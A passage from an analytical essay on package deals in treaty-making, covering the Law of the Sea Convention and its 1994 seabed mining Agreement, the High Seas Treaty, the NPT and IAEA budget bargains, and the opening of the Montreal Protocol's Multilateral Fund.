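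The conference worked under a "gentleman's agreement", which the General Assembly approved and the conference attached to its rules of procedure, that it would not vote on matters of substance until all efforts at consensus had failed. If somebody asked for a vote, the president could put it off for up to ten days, and the vote could go ahead only if two-thirds of the delegations agreed that further efforts were pointless. Adopting a text then took another two-thirds majority. A single objector could therefore slow the conference but not stop it, so each state had less power to hold up the deal than it would have had under a strict consensus rule.

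The possibility of a vote affected the bargaining even though nobody wanted one. States formed groups around their interests in the sea, so rich and poor countries often belonged to the same group. The coastal states and the landlocked or "geographically disadvantaged" states used to tell each other how many members they had. By Beesley's account, neither side expected to win a vote, but each was reminding the other that it had more than a third of the delegations, enough to block the other, so they had better negotiate.

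In 1975 the chairmen of the three committees each wrote a draft, and the conference called the result the Informal Single Negotiating Text. No government was bound by the text, because none had agreed to it, but a delegation that disliked an article now had to persuade others to change it. The chairmen revised the drafts in 1976 and merged them in 1977. They and the conference president judged whether each proposed change would bring the text closer to consensus. After more revisions, the text became the official draft in 1981.

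Every settlement was provisional until the whole package was ready. When negotiators settled a handful of issues at a session, the press would report that the conference had failed again. The drafting committee had to wait years, then hurriedly recommended between six and seven thousand wording changes. Much of the real negotiation took place in private groups that kept no records. Beesley regretted this but doubted that delegates could have agreed if they had been speaking on the record.

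Near the end, the conference banned reservations, which let a state join a treaty while exempting itself from certain articles. Without the ban, governments could have accepted only the parts of the package they wanted, as they had in 1958.

### What the states traded

The naval powers accepted a twelve-mile territorial sea and in return got a right of "transit passage" through international straits. This right lets ships and aircraft pass without permission and submarines stay submerged, and coastal states may not suspend the traffic.

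Coastal states got an exclusive economic zone of up to 200 miles, in which they control the fish and minerals but must let foreign ships and aircraft pass. This was a large gain for countries with long coastlines, rich or poor. Landlocked states got rights of access to the sea and a claim on fish that their coastal neighbours did not catch. Coastal states kept the right to refuse research by foreign scientists, but failure to reply to a request would count as consent.

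Developing countries as a bloc got the seabed regime. Beesley observed that the Group of 77 could rarely agree on the width of coastal zones or the rights of landlocked states, because its members had different coastlines or none. The deep seabed was the one issue that suited a common position, so it became the main dispute between poorer countries as a group and richer ones, although the older disputes over fish and straits affected far more people.

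### Part XI as adopted

Part XI of the Convention set up the International Seabed Authority to control mining beyond national jurisdiction. Every party had one vote in the Authority's Assembly, which could set general policies. A 36-member Council held the specific powers to regulate miners.

The Authority was also to have its own mining company, called the Enterprise. A company or state that wanted to mine had to propose an area large enough for two mines, and the Authority would reserve half of it for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Parties had to help finance the Enterprise's first mine. Private miners had to sell their technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if it could not buy the equivalent on the open market, and they could be required to do the same for developing countries.

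Production limits on seabed mining protected countries that mined the same metals on land. The ceiling on seabed nickel equalled all the growth in world demand over the five years before mining began, plus 60% of the growth after that. Suppose demand grew by 100,000 tonnes in those five years and then by 20,000 tonnes a year. In the third year of mining, the ceiling would be 100,000 tonnes plus 60% of 60,000, or 136,000 tonnes. Canada, a large nickel producer, worked out the first part of the formula with the United States. Beesley noted drily that many people had since disowned it.

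Fifteen years after commercial mining started, a review conference would re-examine the whole system. If it could not reach agreement within five years, three-quarters of the parties could adopt amendments, which would bind every party once three-quarters had ratified them. A government that joined in 1982 therefore accepted mining rules that others might later rewrite without its consent.

### The vote of 1982

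Seabed mining looked like the weak point of the package well before the negotiations ended. *The U.N. Law of the Sea Conference* (1979), written by a participant in several sessions, warned that it could deadlock the whole negotiation. In March 1981 delegates from 158 countries arrived in New York expecting to finish. Multinational Monitor's *Law of the Sea* (1981) reported that the new Reagan administration had announced a week earlier that it would not conclude the treaty before reviewing it, and had then dismissed its acting chief negotiator, George Aldrich, and several colleagues.

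The administration returned in 1982 with six objectives. It wanted a regime that would not deter mining, would guarantee access for qualified companies, would give it influence over decisions in proportion to its interests and contributions, and could not be amended without its approval. It also wanted to avoid bad precedents for international organisations and to have a treaty that the Senate would accept, without compulsory technology transfer or money for national liberation movements. Twelve smaller developed countries set aside 66 pages of American amendments and sought a compromise on what seemed achievable. They worked until the closing hours of the last day but could not secure an agreement.

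The United States then insisted on a vote. On 30 April 1982, 130 states, including France and Japan, voted for the Convention. Four voted against it: the United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela. Another 17 abstained, including Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union. Part XI was not the only reason for the opposition. Turkey and Venezuela were mainly concerned about maritime boundaries. The ban on reservations kept the package whole, but it also reduced membership, because these two states could not join and exempt themselves from the articles they disliked.

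The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign. Most other industrial countries signed but held off ratifying. In November 1993 the Convention reached the 60 ratifications it needed to enter into force, nearly all of them from developing countries. It would soon set up a mining authority that very few of its members could pay for.

### What the 1994 Agreement changed

In 1990 the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, began informal talks to rescue the Convention. Franckx, in *Pacta Tertiis and the Agreement for the Implementation*, describes the choice states faced as one between keeping the text with limited membership and changing it in the hope of universal acceptance. After fifteen meetings they chose to change it. Oxman (1994), in *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention*, set the American complaints of 1982 against the new terms one by one. The main changes were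 these:

| Subject | Part XI in 1982 | The 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General policy | Assembly decides, one state one vote | Assembly needs the Council's collaboration, and acts on its recommendations on money |
| Seats on the Council | No guaranteed seat for the United States | A guaranteed seat for the largest economy, which was the United States |
| Council votes | Two-thirds, three-quarters or consensus, depending on the subject | Where consensus is not required, two-thirds, and any three states in a four-member group of major interests can block |
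| Budget | No guaranteed control for large contributors | Large contributors sit on a Finance Committee that works by consensus |
| Production limits | Ceiling linked to nickel demand | Removed; limits on subsidies instead |
| Technology | Compulsory transfer | Removed; a general duty to cooperate that respects intellectual property |
| Access to sites | Authority could choose among qualified applicants | First come, first served; blocking an approved application is hard |
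| The Enterprise | Parties finance its first mine | No duty to finance it; it must start through joint ventures |
| Fees | $500,000 to apply, then $1 million a year | $250,000 to apply; annual fee and detailed payment terms removed |
| Review conference | Could bind a state without its consent | Removed |

The negotiators barely changed the text on one objection, that money could go to liberation movements. Any such payment already required surplus mining revenue and a consensus in the Council, and it now also required a consensus in the Finance Committee. Oxman, a former senior member of the American delegation, concluded that the changes substantially met the industrial countries' objections. He was arguing for ratification, but Ken Adelman, who had helped the Reagan administration lobby allies against the treaty, came to agree with him. UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. Accession to the Law of the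 Sea Convention* quotes Adelman's later view that "virtually all the barnacles" were gone.

The legal method was unusual because more than sixty states had already ratified the original terms. The negotiators left the old articles in the Convention but declared that many of them "shall not apply". The two texts count as a single instrument, and the 1994 text prevails where they conflict. Any state that ratified the Convention afterwards automatically accepted the new terms. Governments could also apply the new terms provisionally, so the old mining system never came into operation.

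The General Assembly adopted the Agreement in July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with 7 abstentions. Developing countries had given up most of what they had won on mining, for several reasons. Commercial mining was no longer expected until the next century, so they gave up less by conceding than they would have in 1982. Many governments had become more sympathetic to markets. A mining authority without rich members would have had almost no money, and developing coastal states already had their 200-mile zones. Russia abstained because it thought the terms for early investors favoured the United States, which suggests that rich states also disagreed among themselves over how to divide the gains from mining.

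### Who joined afterwards

Germany joined in 1994, Italy in 1995, and France, Japan and China in 1996. Britain and Russia followed in 1997 and the European Union in 1998. The Convention now has about 170 parties, including the EU.

The evidence that the mining terms had kept Britain and Germany out is unusually good. They refused to sign, gave their reasons, and joined after the other states had changed the terms. The end of the Cold War probably helped, and they had more to lose by staying out as the convention's entry into force approached. But they seem unlikely to have joined without the changes, since the original text had been open to them for twelve years.

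The same sequence did not lead the United States to join the treaty. It signed the Agreement in July 1994 and was a provisional member of the Authority until 1998. In 1982 the administration had told Congress that the Senate would approve the treaty if the President's objectives were met. A Senate committee approved it in 2004 and again in 2007, but the full Senate has never voted, and ratification needs two-thirds of the senators voting. Other states had conceded nearly everything American negotiators asked for, but a later group of senators had their own objections.

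The Seabed Authority has stayed close to its original purpose. It has signed about thirty exploration contracts, set aside areas of the Pacific floor for protection and spent years drafting rules for commercial mining, which has yet to begin under its control. It has not acquired power over shipping or fishing. This is only modest evidence against mission drift, because the Authority has little revenue and a Finance Committee that works by consensus, which leaves it few means of expanding. It also could not have diverted money from the navigation rules, because governments and courts apply them without its help.

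One of the American amendments later gave leverage to Nauru, a small Pacific island state. The 1994 Agreement requires the Council to adopt mining rules within two years of a request from a state whose company intends to apply to mine. Nauru, which sponsors such a company, made the request in 2021. The Council missed the 2023 deadline, and mining companies have pressed it to finish the rules ever since.

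### Can a non-party pick the parts it likes?

The American refusal raised the question of whether a state could reject Part XI and still claim transit passage and an economic zone. Several delegations said in December 1982 that it could not, because the rights came as a package. According to UNCLOS Debate's *The Law of the Sea*, the United States replied in March 1983 that this supposed all-or-nothing choice was "without foundation or precedent in international law". Two days later, President Reagan proclaimed an American economic zone of 200 miles.

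States that have not joined a treaty are not bound by it and cannot claim rights under it, but they are bound by customary law, which grows out of what states do in the belief that the law requires it. Caminos and Molitor (1985), in *Progressive Development of International Law and the Package Deal*, argued that the Convention was an indivisible set of compromises. Outsiders could keep the rights that custom already gave them, but they could not claim new rights that the bargain had created, such as transit passage. The American ambassador James Malone had given this argument some support in 1981, when he told senators that a successful treaty had to be a package deal, but in 1984 he maintained that everything except the mining rules reflected customary law.

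The Convention's text on straits may have described an existing right, since navies had been passing through them for decades much as it now allows. This argument is good for straits but weaker for provisions that states plainly invented at the conference.

In *The United States and the Law of the Sea After UNCLOS III* (1983), the American international lawyer Jonathan Charney tested whether each rule could stand apart from the exchange that produced it. Rules that need an organisation or a tribunal cannot become custom. By this test, the United States' rights to its 200-mile fishing zone and continental shelf were already secure without joining. Outside the Convention, it would lose the easier terms for scientists, which coastal states had granted only as part of the bargain, and it would benefit from the limits on coastal claims only if enough other states joined. Charney concluded that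 the United States was likely to be worse off outside the Convention, but would be worse off still if the Convention never took effect.

A year after Caminos and Molitor, Charney (1986) developed the general point in *International Agreements and the Development of Customary International Law*, which asked whether a single rule could pass into custom without the rest of its treaty. For comparison, he looked at the law of treaties, where lawyers had accepted particular rules as custom when they found supporting practice outside the text, without accepting the whole convention. Governments' later conduct fits this approach better than it fits the indivisible package. The US Navy uses straits around the world, and most states do not object, but Iran, which signed the Convention and never ratified it, has said that only parties have the right of transit passage.

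The ban on reservations was meant to hold the package together, but it may have made it slightly easier for non-parties to claim parts of the Convention as customary law. In a 1969 case that Charney discusses, the International Court of Justice refused to treat a rule on seabed boundaries as custom, partly because the treaty containing it allowed reservations. A rule from which no party may exempt itself looks more like general law.

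The dispute moved to mining in April 2025, when President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in areas beyond national jurisdiction. The legal basis was a 1980 American law. Within days, the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that also explores under the Authority's contracts, applied for permission to mine in the Pacific. In January 2026 the US ocean agency adopted a rule that lets companies apply for exploration and commercial recovery together, and the subsidiary refiled for a larger area.

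The Authority and many governments, including China's, say that nobody may mine the common seabed without the Authority's approval. The United States holds that mining is a freedom of the high seas, which it never gave up. On Charney's reasoning, the Authority's licensing system cannot bind a non-party because it depends on an organisation, but a simpler rule that no state may take the seabed for itself might bind one. In 1985, Caminos and Molitor went further and thought custom might come to require that only the international regime govern such mining, whatever happened to Part XI.

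### Was the package premature?

Haas thought the issues had been packaged prematurely, and he blamed a strategy that weaker countries had first used in trade talks. The blog *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* quotes his description of the issues as a heterogeneous group united only by being "situated on or under the water", but argues that all of them affected how far coastal states could extend their territory. Governments resisted a limited right to fish or drill far offshore because they expected it to grow into a claim to the sea itself.

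That reply is convincing for the coastal issues. A twelve-mile limit closes the Strait of Gibraltar unless the same treaty keeps it open, so negotiators could hardly settle the limit and leave passage for later. The reply is much less convincing for technology transfer, which has no bearing on whether submarines may pass through a strait.

The financial terms for mining are a better test of Haas's charge. Sebenius (1984), in *Negotiating the Law of the Sea*, analysed how delegates reached an elaborate agreement on these terms and on paying for the Enterprise. Nobody knew whether mining would be profitable. Under one option in the Convention, a company would pay a small charge on its output plus a share of its mining profits. That share started at 35% and could reach 70% once the company had recovered its costs and was earning high returns. Disagreement about future profits made the deal easier,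 because a government that expected high profits could look forward to the 70% share, while a company that feared poor returns would pay little if it was right.

The negotiators bargained cleverly over the payment terms, but the 1994 Agreement cancelled those terms before any mine had opened and replaced them with general principles for the Authority to fill in later. Haas was therefore largely right about the timing on mining, since the negotiators had written detailed rules for an industry that did not exist. Still, they may not have been able to leave mining out. The Group of 77 had made it a central demand, and nobody can know whether its members would have accepted transit passage without it. A short promise of shared control, with the details postponed, might have served both sides better in 1982.

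Beesley called the conference a "smashing success" and estimated that its members had negotiated more than 97% of the articles by consensus. But Canada had benefited from the coastal zones and the nickel ceiling, and counting articles gives a routine provision the same weight as one that keeps the United States out. His explanation of where the talks had worked is more convincing. Delegates succeeded on issues where rich and poor countries shared interests, and did worse where the two groups were opponents, as they often were in the seabed committee. The package did achieve its first purpose for the naval powers, which got the passage through straits they had wanted in 1967, though it took far longer than Washington had expected.

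### A second package for the high seas

States tried a package deal again when negotiating over marine life beyond national jurisdiction. In 2011 they agreed to treat four subjects "together and as a whole", largely because the European Union wanted protected areas and developing countries wanted a share of any profits from the genes of deep-sea organisms. The UN adopted the resulting treaty, usually called the High Seas Treaty, in June 2023.

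The first element covers marine genetic resources, such as microbes from which a company might develop a drug. Scientists must notify a public information system when they collect samples, and parties must share the benefits. Developing countries got funding that does not depend on a commercial discovery, but not strict tracking of every sample. Each developed party must pay an annual contribution to a special fund, initially set at half of what it pays towards the treaty's regular budget. This is more dependable than the benefit sharing in Part XI, which promised revenue from mines that never opened.

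The second element lets the parties create protected areas. If consensus fails, a three-quarters majority can decide, which addresses the conservationists' fear that one fishing nation could veto everything. A party can still opt out of a particular measure by objecting on limited grounds. The third element requires environmental impact assessments of planned activities that could do serious harm, but the state in charge of the activity decides whether it goes ahead. The fourth, on capacity building and marine technology, requires richer parties to cooperate in providing help on terms agreed by the countries concerned, and has no equivalent of the compulsory transfer that Reagan rejected.

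The treaty received its 60th ratification in September 2025 and entered into force on 17 January 2026, when it had more than 80 parties. The Convention took almost twelve years from its opening for signature to enter into force. The United States signed the new treaty in 2023 but has not ratified it. Russia dissociated itself from the consensus when the UN adopted the text and has not signed. The European Union, France, Spain, China, Japan and South Korea have joined, and several of them have large fleets that fish far from home. Their participation matters for protected areas. But the treaty must not undermine the regional bodies that already regulate fishing, so a decision to protect part of the ocean may not keep fishing boats out unless those bodies agree.

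## Nuclear non-proliferation: inspections in exchange for technical help

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970, lets the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons for the time being. Every other member gives up nuclear weapons and accepts inspections. In return, the treaty promises help with civilian nuclear technology and negotiations towards disarmament. Some proposals for AI treaties borrow this exchange.

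The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections, called safeguards, which rely mainly on bookkeeping. A government declares how much uranium and plutonium it holds at each site and reports what enters and leaves. Inspectors compare these records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras between visits. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships out 80 kg, so it should hold 520 kg. If inspectors find only 512 kg, the missing 8 kg is roughly what the Agency thinks a country would need to make one bomb. The cause may be a measurement error, but the government has to explain the difference.

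Inspectors can't find undeclared material by checking a government's books. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. In 1997 the Agency's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors wider access, but states choose whether to accept it.

### How the promises entered the treaty

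The United States presented its first draft of the treaty in August 1965, and the Soviet Union followed in September. Neither draft obliged anyone to share civilian technology or to negotiate on disarmament. The Soviet draft had no safeguards, and under the American one members would only have had to cooperate in facilitating them. The two governments were mostly arguing about whether NATO could give West Germany a share in controlling nuclear weapons.

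The eight non-aligned countries on the disarmament committee in Geneva (Brazil, Burma, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden) argued that a ban on new nuclear powers should come with, or lead to, tangible steps to halt the arms race. In November 1965 the UN General Assembly took up their argument and called for "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers.

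The identical drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union produced in August 1967 recognised a right to civilian nuclear energy but included no duty to help other countries use it. They mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico proposed obligations on both assistance and disarmament, and the next drafts included much of its proposal as Articles IV and VI. Sweden then secured a reference to ending the arms race "at an early date". A last revision in May 1968 extended the exchange of information to equipment and materials, and mentioned the needs of developing areas.

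Article VI obliges members to negotiate in good faith, but it sets no deadline, lists no weapons and names nobody to judge whether they have complied. India had wanted something more specific, but the two superpowers argued that tying the treaty to particular disarmament measures would probably prevent both.

It is hard to show that these additions brought in states that would otherwise have refused. Mexico joined after getting most of the terms it asked for, but it had already signed a treaty in 1967 banning nuclear weapons from Latin America, so it would probably have joined anyway. India pressed for disarmament harder than almost any other state but did not join.

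The evidence is better for West Germany, Italy and Japan, which feared that inspectors would slow their nuclear industries or leak their secrets while American firms faced no inspections. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to safeguards, a small concession. West Germany and Italy still waited until 1975 to ratify, after the European Community's nuclear agency had negotiated its own arrangement with the IAEA, and Japan waited until 1976. These states were bargaining over the inspections themselves, and they got a lighter system. The model agreement of 1971 confined routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" in each plant.

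### Two jobs and two ways of paying

The IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its Statute tells it to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose. Under the Statute, promotion is the original mission and large-scale inspection is a later addition, the reverse of the order that people worried about mission drift usually assume. The Group of 77 (2025) relies on this history when it calls technical cooperation the Agency's "main statutory function". The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5*, from May 2026, instead relies on the safeguards agreements, arguing that the Agency is legally obliged to inspect and must have the money to do so.

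IAEA members pay for safeguards through the regular budget. Each owes an assessed share, based on the scale the UN uses for its own budget. Most technical help is paid for by the Technical Cooperation Fund. Members set a target for the fund each year, but contributions are voluntary, whereas richer members of the ozone fund owe assessed shares.

The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million. Verification, which is nearly all safeguards, gets €171.4 million of that, or 39% of the operating budget. The Technical Cooperation Fund's target is €98 million for each of 2026 and 2027, and the Agency expects to have about €92 million for its core projects. Members cancelled a planned rise of 3.8% a year to cover inflation, so inspections and technical help both face a cut in real terms.

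In practice, the division between secure and insecure money is not strict. Verification had another €51 million in unfunded needs for 2026, nearly a quarter of its total needs, which the Agency hopes donors will cover. The regular budget also pays €31 million for managing technical cooperation and €96 million for work on nuclear power, health, food and the environment. Together with the Fund's target, this brings promotion to about €225 million, well above the assessed money for inspection.

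Developing countries are still dissatisfied. According to the Group of 77, the Agency had about €59 million in approved projects it could not pay for in 2025, equal to nearly 60% of the Fund's budget. The Group of 77 (2026) also wants the regular budget to reflect the "equal importance" of promotion, safety and safeguards.

### The budget settlement of 2003

Inspection and technical help became a package deal in 2003. Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency had held its budget flat, after inflation, since the mid-1980s, while the inspectors' work grew. In a November 2002 statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, warned that safeguards were short of at least $20 million a year and that he could no longer guarantee their credibility without more money. Hansard's *International Atomic Energy Agency* records that Britain supported an increase.

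Most governments on the board could see the case for more inspection money, but developing countries had little reason to approve it alone. Budget decisions need a two-thirds majority on the 35-member board, which in practice tries to settle them by consensus. With the deadline close, ElBaradei told members that failure would take the Agency into "uncharted territory", according to the IAEA. Two ambassadors, from Peru and Spain, concluded that only a negotiation on several issues at once could produce a deal. The IAEA's *Report to the Board of Governors by the Co-Chairmen* (2003) contains their package, including these figures in millions of dollars at 2003 prices:

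| Programme | 2003 budget | Requested for 2004 | Agreed for 2004 | Planned for 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 89.3 | 108.5 | 100.4 | 108.7 |
| Nuclear techniques for development and environment | 27.8 | 29.2 | 28.9 | 30.0 |
| Safety and security | 20.8 | 24.1 | 22.0 | 22.3 |
| Managing technical cooperation | 15.2 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 15.6 |
| All programmes | 245.0 | 272.1 | 260.0 | 270.1 |

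Verification received more than three-quarters of the planned increase. The promotional programmes in the regular budget were to get about 17 cents for every extra dollar planned for verification by 2007.

The main concessions to developing countries are not in the table. From 2005, negotiators would base the Fund's targets on changes in the regular budget and in prices, so a future increase in inspection funding would strengthen the case for more technical help. The package also delayed a plan to phase out "shielding", which the IAEA describes as partial relief on safeguards contributions. The phase-out had been due to start in 2004, but most of the states concerned now had until 2008. The Agency also suspended for a year a charge on countries receiving its projects, and gave members in arrears ten years to pay instead of five. Much of the side payment therefore took the form of lower contributions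 to the cost of inspections.

The board approved the package in July 2003, and the IAEA called it the first significant budget increase in more than a decade and a half. But the plan gave inspectors roughly the budget requested for 2004 only in 2007, and about $21 million less than requested over the four years. Linkage probably doesn't explain all of the delay, because governments that had resisted budget growth for fifteen years had their own reasons to spread out the cost.

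The argument continued after the settlement. World Nuclear News' *Bumpy road to budget deal* describes a later American-led push for more money that produced an increase of only 2.7%.

Verification funding has grown faster than the Fund's target since 2004. At the exchange rate in that year's budget, verification received about €94 million and the Fund's target was €69 million. By 2026 verification funding had risen by about 80%, or by two-thirds without the shared overheads that the Agency now charges to it. The Fund's target had risen by 42%, less than inflation. In May 2026 the Group of 77 was still asking for the two to move "in tandem". Its members had won a principle for future negotiations in 2003, but the richer states never treated it as a formula.

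### Did promotion weaken inspection?

Verification took 38% of the programme budget in 2004 and 39% in 2026, so the budgets do not support the claim that promotion crowded out inspection. The long budget squeeze before 2003 came from a zero-growth policy that the main contributors favoured across the UN system. The strongest complaint about crowding out now comes from the countries that receive technical help.

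A more serious objection is that civilian help can bring a state closer to a bomb. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow tested this in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), using data on the Agency's projects since 1972. States that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which covers making, using and reprocessing reactor fuel, were more likely to start seeking nuclear weapons. Governments already interested in a bomb may have been more likely to ask for that help, which could explain part of the link. Fuel cycle help is also a small part of today's programme. In the 2026 plan, nuclear power, the fuel cycle and waste management together account for less than 8% of technical cooperation, while human health accounts for 27%.

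In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the programme had given more than $55 million in help between 1997 and 2007 to Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, all of which Washington listed as sponsors of terrorism. American officials had reviewed 1,565 proposed projects and identified a possible proliferation risk in 43, of which the Agency approved 34. An official's concern doesn't prove that anybody misused a project, but the figures suggest that the Agency seldom refuses help on these grounds.

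In 2008, Syria wanted the Agency's help with a study for a nuclear power station. Inspectors were then investigating a Syrian building that Israel had bombed the year before, and which the United States said was a secret reactor. The United States, Canada and Australia objected to the help, while ElBaradei and many developing countries replied that suspicion was not proof. The board approved the study, which embarrassed the inspectorate but did not stop its investigation. In 2011 the Agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor.

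The argument for keeping inspections and technical help together is that most members would otherwise see little benefit in belonging. The same American office reported in an earlier audit, in 1997, that the main donors considered safeguards the Agency's most important task, while most developing countries thought technical help just as important. The donors paid for that help partly to keep those countries' support for inspections. Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the Agency, *Inspectors for Peace* (2022), traces the combination back to the Agency's founding, when the offer of technology helped make inspections acceptable to governments that disliked outside controls.

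Withdrawing technical help has been less useful as a punishment for violations. In 1994 the board suspended most of its aid to North Korea for obstructing inspectors, and within days North Korea left the Agency. In 2007 the board froze or limited 22 of Iran's 55 aid projects to comply with UN sanctions, and Iran went on enriching uranium. Both governments valued their nuclear programmes far more than any help the Agency could withdraw.

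### Who joined, who stayed out and who left

The treaty has 191 members, according to VietnamPlus' *11th NPT Review Conference under Vietnam's Presidency concludes*. That total normally includes North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The other members have never formally settled North Korea's status. India, Israel and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, never joined.

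Many states accepted the treaty because they did not want their neighbours to build bombs, or because an ally already protected them. France and China did not join until 1992. South Africa dismantled its weapons and joined in 1991, and Brazil held out until 1998. Those late decisions followed changes of government or security policy more closely than changes in technical help.

Countries outside the treaty can also receive technical help, because eligibility depends on IAEA membership. Pakistan and Israel have both been eligible. The larger benefit, commercial trade in reactors and fuel, was harder for outsiders to obtain until 2008, when the main supplier countries made an exception for India. India agreed to inspections at its civilian plants and kept its weapons. The exception weakened one of the inducements to join, because India had shown that a sufficiently important country could get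 this trade without joining.

### The disarmament promise and the conference of 2026

Non-nuclear members once had strong leverage over Article VI because the treaty was to run for 25 years, after which a conference would decide how long to extend it. In 1995 the non-nuclear members agreed to make it permanent as part of a package that included principles on disarmament, stricter reviews and a resolution, important to Arab states, on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The nuclear powers got a permanent treaty at once, but the commitments they gave in return depended on later conferences.

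Those conferences take place about every five years and adopt their conclusions by consensus. They last agreed on a document in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The latest conference lasted four weeks in New York and ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* describes this as the third consecutive failure. The conference's president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

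The immediate obstacle seems to have been Iran. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* says the United States insisted on references to Iran's nuclear programme. By the last day, negotiators had cut the text on Iran to a bracketed line that Tehran must never develop nuclear weapons, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). They still failed to reach agreement, although they had also removed a statement of concern about North Korea and a direct call for Washington and Moscow to negotiate a successor to New START, the treaty limiting their arsenals, which had expired in February.

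Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also broke down over a single regional issue, and argues that reviews should not focus on such issues. Jiji Press instead attributed the 2026 failure to differences over disarmament. The two explanations are compatible. The draft text failed over Iran, but it already offered little on disarmament, which gave other governments less reason to fight for it.

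Many members and campaigners think the nuclear powers have broken their side of the bargain. After the talks, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons accused them of frustrating disarmament and expanding their arsenals. In *The Bomb Wins Again*, Rauf (2026) complained that three conferences in a row had failed to agree on one substantive sentence about disarmament. The Arms Control Association also blamed the treaty's five nuclear powers for the lack of meaningful new steps. In their defence, the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to 12,241 in January 2025. But most of that reduction came from American and Russian decisions after the Cold War, and some arsenals are growing again. In *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, published that November, Khotcholava (2026) still found members divided over disarmament,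 non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

Courts have not helped the complainants much. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. The Marshall Islands later sued Britain over this duty, but in 2016 the court dismissed the case by the president's casting vote, finding that no legal dispute had existed when the case began. In 2017 frustrated governments adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined it.

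The disarmament promise is legally stronger than the promise of technical help. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty binds every member, while contributions to the IAEA's Technical Cooperation Fund are voluntary. Yet the IAEA expects to have about 94% of the Fund's target available for core projects in 2026, and progress on Article VI can't be measured in this way. Because the Fund has a set amount and date, a missed payment is visible within a year. Rich states that want more money for inspectors must also repeatedly seek approval from a board on which the recipients of technical help have votes.

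The recipients' leverage is limited, as the slow growth of the Fund shows, and the Agency's annual meetings can fail. RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026) quotes Russia's mission in Vienna as saying that the September 2026 General Conference adopted none of its five customary resolutions, which guide work on both safeguards and technical cooperation. Still, a government disappointed by one year's budget can bargain again the next year. On disarmament, by contrast, non-nuclear states gave up their best chance to refuse when they made the treaty permanent. They can still threaten to leave, but leaving would also free their neighbours from the restraint that made the treaty worth joining.

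## The Montreal Protocol: a separate fund that brought in developing countries

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer, which governments agreed in 1987, initially covered eight chemicals. Five were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), common in refrigerators and foam, and three were halons, common in fire extinguishers. These chemicals destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The original terms required members to halve their use of CFCs and freeze their use of halons.

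In 1990 members added a fund to cover poorer countries' costs of complying. China and India, which had stayed out, joined within two years. Every country now belongs, according to KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment*. Members have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals on the treaty's list.

### Why China and India mattered

When members met in London in June 1990, about 60 governments had joined the treaty. Mostafa Tolba, head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), said they already accounted for more than 90% of the production and use of the chemicals. His speech appears in UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). On those figures, more members would have added little to the treaty's coverage at the time.

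Tolba was worried about growth in developing countries' use of the chemicals. China and India had 37% of the world's population, as the Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990) reported, and few of their households owned a refrigerator. The Protocol let a developing country use up to 0.3 kg of the chemicals per person each year, while countries outside the treaty had no limit. If China and India, with about two billion people between them, had reached 0.3 kg per person, they would have used 600,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of world use in the mid-1980s.

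### What the London meeting gave them

The 1987 text allowed developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to meet each deadline, but it promised them little help. In London, their delegates asked for new money controlled by the treaty's members and for access to the substitutes that Western companies were developing. One delegate complained that rich countries said they could not guarantee the transfer of safe technology, even though they could pass laws to stop the transfer of harmful technology.

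The meeting created a Multilateral Fund, kept the ten-year delay and extended it to newly listed chemicals. Members also agreed to take "every practicable step" to transfer the best substitutes on fair and favourable terms, a much weaker commitment than the compulsory technology transfer in the original seabed mining rules. But the Fund could cover patents and royalties, so it could pay for an Indian factory's licence without any government forcing a company to hand over its inventions.

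Another clause reversed the usual arrangement by giving recipients leverage over donors, and some protection if donors failed to pay. A developing country that could not comply because it had not received enough money or technology could notify the secretariat. The other members then had to meet and decide what to do before they could start non-compliance proceedings against it.

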